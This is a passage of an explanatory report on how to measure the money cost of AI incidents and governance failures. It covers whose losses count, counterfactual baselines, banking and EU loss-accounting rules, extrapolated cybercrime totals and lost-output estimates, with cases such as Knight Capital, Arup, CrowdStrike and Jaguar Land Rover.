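# Methods for Measuring the Dollar Cost of AI Incidents and Governance Failures

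## Whose loss a damage figure counts, and against what baseline

The cost of an AI incident is the harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes or helps to cause, expressed in money. Courts need this figure to set compensation, insurers to set premiums, investors to judge how much value a company has lost after a failure, and regulators to decide which failures deserve their attention. Economists, accountants and lawyers developed methods for all of these purposes before anyone applied them to AI, mostly by studying corporate scandals, share prices and cyberattacks.

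The methods measure different losses. Two competent analysts can study the same incident, make no arithmetic errors and still publish figures that differ by a factor of ten, because one added up the customers' repair bills and the other measured how far the supplier's shares fell. A reader needs to know what each analyst counted before asking which figure is right.

### AI incidents and governance failures

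An event counts as an AI incident when an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. This definition follows the OECD's. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, lists the qualifying harms as injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation. The system need not malfunction, since misuse also counts. In one real case, an outage that was among several on Amazon's shopping site in early 2026, Amazon says an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

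*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded incidents for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws a tighter boundary by requiring a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. That link can still involve people, and one of the study's six routes to harm is a human overseer's failure to catch an error. The boundary excludes harm that never takes the form of a distinct event, such as the effects of AI's energy consumption or of students' overreliance on chatbots. A total of incident costs will therefore omit these harms, which may well be large.

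A governance failure is a breakdown in a company's direction, supervision or honesty with investors, whether or not a system malfunctions. In April 2026, US prosecutors made public an indictment accusing the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, a bankrupt seller of AI business software, of fabricating "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). If the charges are true, no AI system had to fail for investors and lenders to lose money. Governance failures and AI incidents can also overlap, for instance when a company knows that its product is dangerous and hides this from its shareholders.

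### Victims, shareholders and society

Every damage figure depends on whose losses it includes. A private loss is what an incident costs one party, including money that ends up with someone else. The social cost is everyone's losses from the incident minus everyone's gains.

Suppose that a payment system sends $1,000 of a shop's money to a stranger, who keeps it. The shop has a private loss of $1,000, and the stranger gains the same amount. Economists call this a transfer, meaning a loss to one party that is an equal gain to another. It adds nothing to the social cost, because the two together are no poorer. The hours that the shop's staff spend chasing the money do add to the social cost. So do repairs, even though the technician receives what the shop pays, because the technician gives up a day that could have gone into other work.

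Both measures are valid, since the shop can rightly want its whole $1,000 back even though the country has not become $1,000 poorer. The mistake is to report a private loss as a cost to the economy.

Gross loss is the loss before recoveries such as refunds and insurance payments, and net loss is what remains after them. The source of a recovery hardly matters to the victim, but it matters a good deal when measuring the cost to society. If the stranger returns the $1,000, the original transfer is reversed. If an insurer pays the shop's repair bill, the insurer bears the loss instead, so an analyst who subtracts the insurance payment gets the shop's net loss right but understates the cost to society. Compensation likewise moves a loss from the customer to the supplier, and so to the supplier's shareholders. Adding the customers' gross losses to the supplier's compensation bill therefore counts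 the same money twice. Adding the customers' losses to a fall in the supplier's share price can cause the same error less visibly, because investors mark the shares down partly in expectation of that bill.

One school of thought on company disclosure holds that shareholders' losses can more or less stand in for everyone else's, because harm to outsiders eventually returns to the company as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from the filings of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The study compares 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. It used language models, checked against human coders,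 to sort incidents and disclosed risks into the same 24 types. Of the 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the event, half belonged to a type of risk that the company had disclosed at neither time.

Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to areas such as the information ecosystem, democratic processes and the distribution of power. In one case from November 2024, independent Turkish media outlets lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms. Google's parent company, Alphabet, named no such risk in its filings before or after. The outlets plainly suffered a private loss, but Alphabet's shareholders may not have. To estimate the social cost, an analyst would need to know where the readers went, since other sites may have gained some of the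 advertising income, and would need to put a value on the damage to press freedom.

Allmendinger and colleagues counted types of risk, not dollars, and a risk missing from a filing may still cost the company money later. The undisclosed share also depends on how finely harms are sorted. It fell from 50% to 26% when the researchers accepted any disclosed AI harm as a match. Even 26% is a lot to leave out, and a damage figure based only on investors' potential losses will tend to miss harms that spread across the public.

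### What would have happened otherwise

A loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the incident. The latter, called the counterfactual or, often by lawyers, the "but-for" world, has to be estimated. If a shop's checkout fails on a Tuesday, the natural estimate is what it sells on other Tuesdays. This is adequate if nothing else was affecting sales, but it overstates the loss if the shop was already losing customers and understates it if the checkout failed on the first day of a promotion.

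For AI incidents, it is also hard to decide what the baseline should exclude. Amazon maintains that the cause of its outage was unrelated to AI, and that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a different account from the *Financial Times*, in which an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but the phrase was gone by the time the meeting took place. The two accounts imply different numbers of outages to include in the damage figure.

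They also would not settle the cost of the single outage that Amazon concedes, because that depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the tool gave correct advice, the whole outage counts as a cost of the tool's error. If it is a world in which the engineer read the same outdated wiki unaided, the outage might have happened anyway, in which case the tool cost next to nothing. If it is a world with better safeguards around the website, an analyst would attribute most of the loss to their absence. All three baselines are reasonable, but they suit different questions, so anyone who publishes a figure for "the cost of AI" in such a case ought to state which one it rests on.

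Fraud makes the baseline even harder to set because the starting value may itself be false. According to CFO Dive, iLearningEngines reached a valuation of $1.4 billion after it merged with a listed shell company in April 2024. That August, the short seller Hindenburg Research published a report claiming that the vast majority of the company's revenue did not exist, and the shares fell by 54%. Measured against the previous day's price, the whole fall is a loss. But if the prosecutors are right, honest accounts would never have supported that price. In that case, someone who bought shares in June 2024 lost money by overpaying for them, the seller gained the amount overpaid, and the report only revealed the loss.

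US securities law requires investors to show "loss causation", a link between the misstatement and the money they lost. Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that defended the former chief executive, announced in March 2026 that a federal court had dismissed an investor lawsuit over the company's revenue reporting. The judge found that the investors had not adequately alleged a false statement on which they could sue, the required state of mind, or loss causation. The ruling came before the indictment became public and did not decide the criminal charges. Under the ruling, the 54% fall in the share price did not by itself amount to a legal claim for damages.

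### When the counting starts and stops

The period matters as much as the baseline, and a longer period does not always give a larger figure. On the evening of an outage, a shop may report every missed order as lost, then find over the next month that many customers came back and placed their orders. Refunds that arrive later can also reduce the loss. Lawsuits, cancelled contracts and higher borrowing costs increase it, but may take years to appear. By then, so much else has happened to the company that it is hard to tell which of its losses the incident caused.

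The measured loss at iLearningEngines depends heavily on the dates chosen. The indictment describes a scheme running from January 2019 to April 2025. The share price reacted to the Hindenburg report in August 2024, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025. An analyst who measures only the share price reaction will leave out whatever lenders lost in the bankruptcy, and one who starts in 2019 has to trace investors and lenders who came and went over several years.

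Even the starting date can be uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents, and used the date listed in a database for the other 865. Their findings held with either date because they compared filings months apart. A cost estimate that compares the week of an incident with the week before is much more sensitive to an error in the date.

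There is also the matter of losses that have not happened yet. A realized loss is money that identifiable victims have already paid out or lost because of an incident. An expected loss is an average over what might happen, and in the simplest case equals the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

If a company faces a 2% chance each year of losing $10 million, its expected loss is $200,000 a year, although in any given year it loses either nothing or $10 million.

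Perset and Aranda draw a related distinction between AI incidents, in which harm has occurred, and AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. They class near misses as hazards. A near miss may have no realized loss and still reveal a large expected loss, so an insurer may care about it more than an accountant does. Most real incidents involve both kinds of loss. A month after a failure, the repair bills are realized losses, while the cost of a lawsuit that customers have threatened is an expected loss. A total that combines the two without labeling them can't be read as a record of past losses or a forecast of future ones.

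### An invented incident

In a hypothetical incident, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its user's behalf) fails for two days at 1,000 business customers. The agent is sold by Vendor, a listed firm worth $50 billion.

| What happens | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers spend on repairs | $60 million |
| Customers wrongly pay to strangers | $40 million |
| Part of the wrong payments recovered | $25 million |
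| Sales that customers miss | $200 million |
| Missed sales made later | $60 million |
| Missed sales that go to rivals | $90 million |
| Missed sales never made | $50 million |
| Margin over avoidable cost, everywhere | 40% |
| Fall in Vendor's shares on the day | 4% |
| Fall in the stock market on the same day | 1% |

A business that misses a sale loses the price but avoids some costs, such as buying the goods it would have sold. The margin over avoidable cost is what remains of the price after subtracting those costs. Here it is 40 cents per dollar of sales, and "everywhere" means that the margin is the same for Vendor's customers and their rivals.

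Each method of measuring damage will produce a different figure from these facts, even if none of the figures contains an error.

### The missing record of costs

Real incidents seldom come with facts as complete as Vendor's. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, state that nobody knows the total financial impact of AI misuse and malfunction because no system consistently tracks and measures it. Public incident databases rely heavily on press reports and record that an event happened far more reliably than what it cost.

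Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech have drafted a framework to fill part of the gap, beginning with the US financial sector. Their researchers reviewed published accounts of AI risk, searched the SEC's database of company filings and compared existing ways of classifying AI risks and costs. The resulting template records the type of incident, its causes, its impacts and background data such as the kind of AI involved and the part of the business using it. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* lists five types of incident: operational failures, decision-support errors, trading anomalies, fraud and misuse, and compliance or privacy failures. Its impact categories separate direct from indirect financial costs.

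Separating out indirect costs is useful for bookkeeping, but it does not distinguish private loss from social cost. When a bank loses customers to a competitor after an outage, the bank has an indirect cost and the competitor has a gain. To estimate the cost to the economy, someone adding up the indirect costs of every bank in the country would have to subtract such gains.

Company filings do not yet supply the missing numbers. HCLTech reports that the search of SEC filings found no explicit reference to an AI incident. Allmendinger and colleagues, using a broader set of companies and a later cut-off date, found that companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The framework is a draft, and Alfi and Cone acknowledge that they have not yet tested it with people who work in the industry, so it is unclear whether two banks hit by the same outage would enter similar costs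 in it.

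## Adding up the money victims actually lose

The simplest way to measure the cost of an incident is to add up what the victims paid out and lost. Each realized loss should have an invoice or bank statement behind it, so an outsider can check the total. The hard parts are choosing which losses to count and, for a national or global figure, estimating the losses of victims who never came forward.

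The direct loss is the money that left the victim's account, such as a misdirected payment or a ransom. Response costs are what the victim spends on technicians, lawyers, replacement equipment and letters to customers. Adding the two gives the gross loss, and subtracting recoveries gives the net loss.

The direct loss is often the best-known part of an incident's cost, but it can be a poor guide to the rest. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites ransomware payments of $4.4 million by Colonial Pipeline and $15 million by the casino operator Caesars. Neither figure includes the cost of disruption, legal fees or clean-up.

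### Two rulebooks from finance

No binding accounting rules exist specifically for AI incidents, but financial regulators have written two sets of rules that would fit fairly well. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* is part of a global standard for the capital that banks must hold against operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems and mistakes. Larger banks must keep ten years of loss records, because a history of high losses can raise the capital they need.

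Under these rules, a bank counts write-downs and settlements, legal and advisory fees directly linked to the event, repairs that return things to how they were before it, and money set aside for a probable loss. It leaves out general maintenance, insurance premiums, and spending that makes the business better than before.

Some of the detailed rules prevent errors that could easily enter AI damage figures. A bank may subtract a recovery only once the money has arrived, so an insurer's promise to pay does not reduce the recorded loss. If the bank sets aside €1 million for a lawsuit and settles a year later for €1.2 million, it adds only the extra €200,000 to the recorded loss. It must also group losses that share a root cause into one event. This matters because the rules ignore events with a net loss below €20,000. A thousand losses of €5,000 from one faulty model count as a single €5 million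 event, but none of them would count if the bank treated them separately.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major failures of their information and communication technology (ICT). Under the act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) lists eight kinds of cost, including stolen funds for which the firm is liable, staff overtime, compensation to customers and "losses due to forgone revenues". The European Commission wanted the method to match banks' existing operational-risk rules as far as possible, and the exclusions are nearly identical.

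| Item | Basel rules | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen funds | Counted | Counted if the firm is liable |
| Repairs that restore the earlier position | Counted | Counted |
| Legal and advisory fees | Counted | Counted |
| Staff overtime and recruitment | Not listed | Counted |
| Lost revenue | Not listed | Counted |
| Upgrades and improvements | Excluded | Excluded |
| Insurance premiums | Excluded | Excluded |
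| Recoveries | Subtracted once paid | Reported separately |

The reporting form in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) has separate fields for gross costs and recoveries, so a reader can work out the net loss. Under the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Guidelines on the estimation of aggregated annual costs and losses* (2024), firms estimate the gross cost and recoveries for each major incident, then total each separately for the year. Firms record later corrections in the year they make them. A theft in December and a refund in February can therefore fall into different annual totals, and the refund may make the second year's losses look unusually low.

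Both rulebooks measure one firm's private loss, so adding up the gross figures of a supplier and its customers can count compensation twice.

Excluding upgrades can matter more than anything else on the list. CSIS puts the cost of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax at $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is at least $1.8 billion with the improvements and about $800–920 million without them. Neither rulebook makes an exception for upgrades that a court imposes. The exclusion is sensible if the better security was worth what the company spent, but less so for any part of the $1 billion that it would never have chosen to spend.

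### The invented incident's bill

Vendor supplied the AI agent that failed. Its 1,000 customers had a direct loss of $40 million that went to strangers and a response cost of $60 million spent on repairs.

gross loss = $40 million + $60 million = $100 million

net loss = $100 million − $25 million = $75 million

The $25 million that customers got back clearly counts as a recovery, because the Basel Committee gives the return of misdirected transfers as an example. But the result depends on details that a single total doesn't show. If $10 million of the repair bill paid for better monitoring than the customers had before, both rulebooks would exclude that amount, leaving a gross loss of $90 million and a net loss of $65 million. If the strangers had agreed to return the $25 million but had not yet paid, the net loss under the Basel rules would still be $100 million.

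The bill also leaves out the $200 million in missed sales. Customers that followed the EU rules would have to include lost revenue, which they can't calculate from receipts alone because they have to estimate what they would have sold. The bill excludes the vendor's own expenses and the fall in its share price as well.

### From receipts to a world total

Most published figures for digital harm cover a country or the whole world, so they depend on extrapolation. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the clearest account of how this works. It was meant to provide a baseline for AI developers whose safety policies refer to a given amount of damage. It reviews 27 estimates, seven taken directly from the original sources and 20 that the researchers worked out roughly from other people's data. The published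 figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions.

The top of that range comes from treating the losses criminals could cause as actual losses. Three models that the RAND Corporation published in 2018 give totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two don't account for the probability of an attack. The third takes the losses of about 900 recorded victims with unusually severe cases and applies them to every business in their sectors. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that $22.5 trillion would be about 22% of world output, and that RAND never meant its models to measure realized losses.

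Complaints to the police have the opposite problem, because many victims never report their losses. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024. If they reported only a tenth of their losses, and other countries lose money in proportion to the size of their economies, the world total is about $630 billion. If they reported nine-tenths, the total is about $70 billion. Other estimates put the share of crimes that victims report at roughly 10–18%, but people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so the share of losses reported may well be higher. The headline of Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares $15.9 billion in reported scams with estimates of more than $500 billion a year. Under-reporting alone would explain that gap only if victims reported about 3% of their losses, which suggests that the two figures cover different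 people or crimes.

Lukosiute and colleagues preferred to combine three sources. Two are surveys that ask a broad sample of people or firms what they lost, whether or not they complained to anyone.

| Component | Source | Annual estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' direct losses | Survey of about 10,000 US adults, 2020 | $200 billion |
| Businesses' direct and response costs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses, 2025 | $200 billion |
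| Spending on prevention | Three market-research firms' totals | $100 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion |

The researchers' 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The business component shows why the range has to be so wide. In the UK survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome. The worst incident cost the harmed businesses £8,260 on average, or $726 per business surveyed. The researchers multiplied this by three to allow for other incidents in the same year, by 1.4 million UK businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK to the world. The product is about $175 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

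The multiplier of three is a judgement, as they acknowledge. The figure would be about $60 billion if each firm's worst incident were its only costly one, and nearly $1.2 trillion if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average victim were as costly as the worst.

For individuals, the US survey gives an average loss of $49 per adult a year across six kinds of crime. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted this for inflation, scaled it up to cover other kinds of crime, and extended it to the US population and the world. The result is sensitive to the share of cybercrime that the six kinds represent. The researchers list that share as 14% in their table of inputs but divide by 30% in the calculation, following the original survey's method. Dividing by 14% would raise individual losses to about $450 billion and the total to about $750 billion, which is still inside the interval.

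The prevention figure is based on worldwide security spending, which market researchers put at between about $155 billion and $244 billion in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion as a midpoint and assumed that half of it went on responding to attacks, a cost the business survey already covers.

The $500 billion leaves out victims' distress and the costs classed as indirect, which include business interruption, stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and lost trust in online services. But it includes prevention and, within response costs, upgraded software, which a total under the Basel rules would not. For only the money lost through attacks and spent on responding to them, $400 billion is a better starting point.

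### Why an AI-driven rise would not show

If AI raised cybercrime by 20%, the central estimate of annual damage would rise from $500 billion to $600 billion. Both figures are well within an interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Errors in loss estimates vary from year to year, so repeating the same calculation annually doesn't give a reliable trend. A multiplier that was always twice too high would still give the right percentage change, but the share of losses that victims report can change, and so do definitions of cybercrime and the mix of scams. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025. Crime may have grown by that much, but if the reported share of losses had risen from 10% to 12.5%, the FBI's total would have gone up by 25% with no increase in crime.

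Even if everyone agreed that losses had risen, the total would not reveal the cause. AI could help criminals reach more victims or take more from each one, while AI-assisted defences reduced the total. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore recommend looking for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools and changes in who scam operations hire.

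### How a few answers can make a total

Surveys can count crimes that victims never reported, but a few large answers can distort their totals, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a great deal. If a survey of 1,000 people represents 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 of them, and one who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. That respondent may have misremembered or included money that the bank later refunded, and researchers seldom check.

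Nobody can report a negative loss, so nothing offsets an exaggerated claim in a survey of losses. In a survey of voting intentions, mistakes in one direction tend to offset mistakes in the other. A small sample can also miss the victims who lost the most, which makes the estimate too low. Florêncio and Herley found surveys in which one or two responses supplied most of the estimate.

The UK business survey is better than most, with random sampling and published definitions, but it collected cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, a category that starts at 250 employees and includes firms with more than 100,000. Lukosiute and colleagues acknowledge that the average may depend heavily on whether one of the largest firms is in the sample.

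Security companies' figures also tend to run high because alarming numbers bring publicity to companies that sell protection, and because the cases a vendor knows best are often the ones bad enough to need its help. The security company eSentire has circulated a figure of $9.5 trillion for 2024, which is 19 times GovAI's central estimate. Lukosiute and colleagues found no published method for eSentire's figure.

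The same cautions apply to a widely quoted survey of companies' losses from AI. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm EY reported that 99% of 975 senior executives, all at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, said their company had lost money because of AI-related risks, and 64% put the loss above $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million, or about $4.3 billion for the whole sample, and called the estimate conservative.

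It may be, but the survey can't establish it. Executives gave their own estimates, and the risks they named most often included breaches of AI regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, which need not involve an incident or a payment to anyone. A loss rate of 99% suggests a very broad definition of loss. It is also hard to square with the finding of Allmendinger and colleagues that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of recorded AI incidents, although a $1 million loss is too small for most companies of this size to disclose. A single large answer can also distort the average. One company with a $500 million loss would add about $0.5 million to it, and applying the average to 10,000 similar companies would turn that one answer into about $5 billion. EY also sells advice on managing AI risk. The survey is decent evidence that executives at large companies believe AI has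 cost them money, but its estimate of the amount is weak.

Insurers' paid claims would be a better check because somebody has verified them, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that closed claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist.

### Losses with a documented figure

In a few cases, a company, a regulator or the police have vouched for a loss figure. In each case, the amount is more certain than AI's role in the loss.

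The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, according to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight had first announced a loss of $440 million. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that ran the firm's order-routing system, and a reused setting reactivated a defunct function on that server. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight then had to get rid of shares it had never meant to own. The system followed fixed instructions and had learned nothing from data, so it was not AI in today's sense. But the case is the best-documented example of how much an automated system can lose before people stop it, and an AI agent with the same access could fail just as fast.

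The case of Zillow, the US property website, is closer to an AI loss. It bought houses to resell, using algorithms to forecast their prices. In November 2021 it shut the business down, wrote down its stock of houses by $304 million and said it expected another $240–265 million of losses in the following quarter. Both figures were estimates, so they were less final than Knight's. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that managers had also raised offers to buy more houses. Opendoor, a rival that also priced houses by algorithm, kept buying. The forecasts clearly contributed, but counting the whole $544–569 million as the cost of a bad model would be wrong, because a more cautious company with the same forecasts would have bought fewer houses and lost less.

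In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million) to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The theft involved no malfunction, and the figure is a gross direct loss that excludes response costs and does not subtract any recovered money. Attributing the loss to AI is unusually easy to justify because, according to police, the employee had suspected the original email but dropped those doubts after the call. Criminals steal comparable sums using only email, so the fraud might have succeeded without the deepfakes, but the evidence suggests that the deepfakes convinced the employee.

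The FBI's figure covers far more cases, but in less detail. The bureau counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report for 2025. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes methods including cloned voices, fake profiles and forged identity documents. The trade site PPC Land reports overall totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, so AI-related cases account for about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

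The average AI-related complaint thus involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. AI is not necessarily the reason for the difference. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or about 70%, and these scams tend to cause large losses with or without AI.

The count covers complaints that mentioned AI, so it depends on what victims noticed or suspected. A victim may blame a deepfake when the scammer used their own voice, and a victim who never suspected that a voice was cloned has no reason to mention AI. The FBI says the figure may be too low. It could also be too high as a measure of the losses that AI caused, because many of these victims might have lost the same money to a scammer who didn't use AI.

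## Estimating the output that an incident prevented

The customers' costs in the hypothetical incident did not include their $200 million in missed sales. To value these, an analyst must estimate what the customers would have sold without the failure, subtract what they did sell, and correct for business that came back later or went to other sellers. The result can easily exceed any other cost of an incident, and it depends more than most costs do on the analyst's assumptions.

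### From missed sales to lost output

The method uses two versions of one formula, the first for the firm and the second for society:

firm's loss = (expected sales − actual sales − sales made later) × margin

society's lost output = (expected sales − actual sales − sales made later − sales made by others) × margin

Recaptured sales are sales that a firm makes up later. Counting the full price of lost sales, rather than only the margin over avoidable cost, gives lost revenue. This overstates lost output because the resources that the avoided costs would have paid for are still available. A shop that misses the sale of a coat still has the coat, or never has to order it, and the cloth and labour can go into something else.

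In the invented incident, Vendor's customers later made $60 million of the sales they had missed, and rivals took $90 million. The margin on all these sales was 40%.

customers' loss = ($200 million − $60 million) × 40% = $56 million

society's lost output = ($200 million − $60 million − $90 million) × 40% = $20 million

The difference is the rivals' gain. A press release that quoted only the missed sales would give $200 million, ten times what society lost.

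The length of a disruption determines which costs count as avoidable. In a two-day outage, a firm still pays its staff, so the loss includes their wages. If the outage lasts three months and the firm lays people off, its own loss shrinks, but society's does not unless the workers find other jobs.

How much lost output a business can recapture varies even more. Someone who wants a particular car may wait two months for it, but a hotel can't sell last night's empty room tomorrow. A factory that normally runs at half capacity can catch up after a stoppage, while one that runs day and night has little spare capacity to do so. Catching up also costs money, usually in overtime, and an analyst should add that cost back to the estimated loss.

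### The CrowdStrike outage

The two best-documented recent cases are the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). Neither was an AI incident, but they are the best available models. The CrowdStrike outage shows what happens when a supplier's faulty software reaches thousands of customers at once, and the JLR attack shows what happens when a large firm's systems stop for weeks. Loss estimates have been published for both, and official statistics provide a check in JLR's case.

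On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. *The Impact of the CrowdStrike Incident in the Stock Market* (Costa, 2025) reports that the company issued a fix after 78 minutes, but airlines canceled about 3,000 flights in the US alone. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated the direct financial loss at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of these companies were disrupted, and they lost an average of $44 million each. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* reported that healthcare companies lost the most in total, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at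 $1.15 billion.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, publishes part of its baseline. It monitors about 6,000 technology companies. On a normal working day, about 300 of them report an interruption, and 18% of those call it critical. On July 19, 700 reported an interruption and 39% of those called it critical, so the number of critical interruptions rose from about 54 to 273. An unrelated fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud service complicates the comparison, because it had already raised the number of companies reporting interruptions to 419 the day before.

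Parametrix's conversion of interruptions into dollars is harder to assess because the company does not disclose the formula in its loss model. Outsiders can't tell whether it subtracted sales that companies made later or costs that they avoided. If it didn't, $5.4 billion is too high as a measure of lost output. Parametrix also left out the effects on smaller businesses that depend on the companies in its sample. That omission makes the figure too low for the whole economy, but it may not offset any overstatement.

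Delta Air Lines published a more transparent figure. In an August 2024 securities filing, it estimated that it lost $380 million in revenue, mostly from refunds and compensation, and spent an extra $170 million on items such as customers' costs and crew. It then subtracted the $50 million it saved on fuel by cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days, for a total of $500 million.

Delta was right to subtract the fuel, which is an avoided cost, but the total is still Delta's private loss. Compensation in cash or air miles transferred value to passengers, some of whom flew with other airlines. The total includes the days passengers lost only to the extent that Delta paid for them. CrowdStrike has also blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's own technology. Other large US airlines recovered sooner, so an analyst who used them as the baseline would attribute only the first part of the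 disruption to the faulty update. One company's claim can also easily be mistaken for an industry's cost, as when Costa gives the same $500 million as the cost to "airlines".

### Three ways to build the counterfactual

The JLR case has enough public data to try out the main ways of estimating what a company would have produced without an incident. JLR shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and stopped making cars for about five weeks.

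The simplest approach is to estimate what the firm would have produced from its own past output. JLR (2026) reported shipping 59,200 vehicles to dealers in the last three months of 2025, 43.3% fewer than a year earlier. With the previous year as the baseline, the shortfall is about 45,000 vehicles. But the company was also winding down its old Jaguar models, paying new US tariffs and selling into a weaker Chinese market. From January to March 2026, with production back to normal, shipments were still 14.5% below the previous year, according to JLR (2026). If those other causes would also have cut the earlier quarter's shipments by 14.5%, the shortfall due to the attack falls to about 30,000.

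The correction is rough because some of the cars that dealers received in early 2026 may have been late deliveries, which would make the underlying decline look milder than it was. Even so, adjusting the baseline for problems that JLR already had removes a third of the apparent damage.

Sales to the public fell by 25.1% in the last quarter of 2025, much less than shipments to dealers, which suggests that dealers sold cars they already had. Those sales kept customers but did not restore the lost production, which would have required the factories to build extra cars later to restock dealers. Over the full year to March 2026, shipments were down 23.2% and retail sales 17.8%, so the restocking was probably far from complete.

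A second approach uses other firms as the baseline. JLR's UK car output fell by 22% in 2025, while Nissan's fell by 3%, according to the MTA, a British manufacturing trade association. JLR built 194,115 cars in the UK that year, according to the accountancy body ICAEW, so its 2024 output must have been about 249,000. If JLR's output had also fallen by 3%, it would have built about 241,000 cars in 2025, or 47,000 more than it did. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hit all British carmakers equally, but the end of the old Jaguar models had no equivalent at Nissan and still inflates the gap.

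A synthetic control compares the harmed firm with a weighted average of several other firms, which can be a closer match than any single firm. The analyst sets the weights so that the average closely tracks the harmed firm's output before the incident. The gap between the two after the incident is the estimated loss. The method needs a long record from before the incident and comparison firms that the incident did not affect. Rivals are often affected because they pick up the harmed firm's customers and grow faster than they otherwise would have. Including them makes the gap larger than the true loss.

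Neither approach says much about suppliers. For these, economists use input-output models, which rest on tables of what each industry buys from every other. Suppose that a carmaker spends half of its revenue on parts, and the parts maker spends a fifth of its revenue on steel. If the carmaker loses £100 of output, the parts maker loses £50 and the steelmaker £10. With many industries, the calculation takes the form

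x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

where f is each industry's sales to final buyers, A records what each industry buys from the others per pound of its own output, I is the identity matrix, and x is the total output that all the industries need to produce. Putting the lost sales into f gives the lost output at every stage.

The lost output is the sum of what each firm adds to the materials it buys, which is £50 + £40 + £10 = £100. The three firms' lost revenues add up to £160, but that total double-counts, because the price of the car already includes the parts and the price of the parts already includes the steel. Even £100 is an upper limit, since the basic model assumes that suppliers can't find other buyers or keep producing for stock. These assumptions are fairly realistic for a week but much less so for a year.

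Suppliers' reports can show which industries to check for lost output. In October 2025, firms in metals, plastics, textiles, wholesale, computer programming and employment agencies told the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) that the JLR incident had reduced their turnover. ONS did not quantify the effect.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate and the official data

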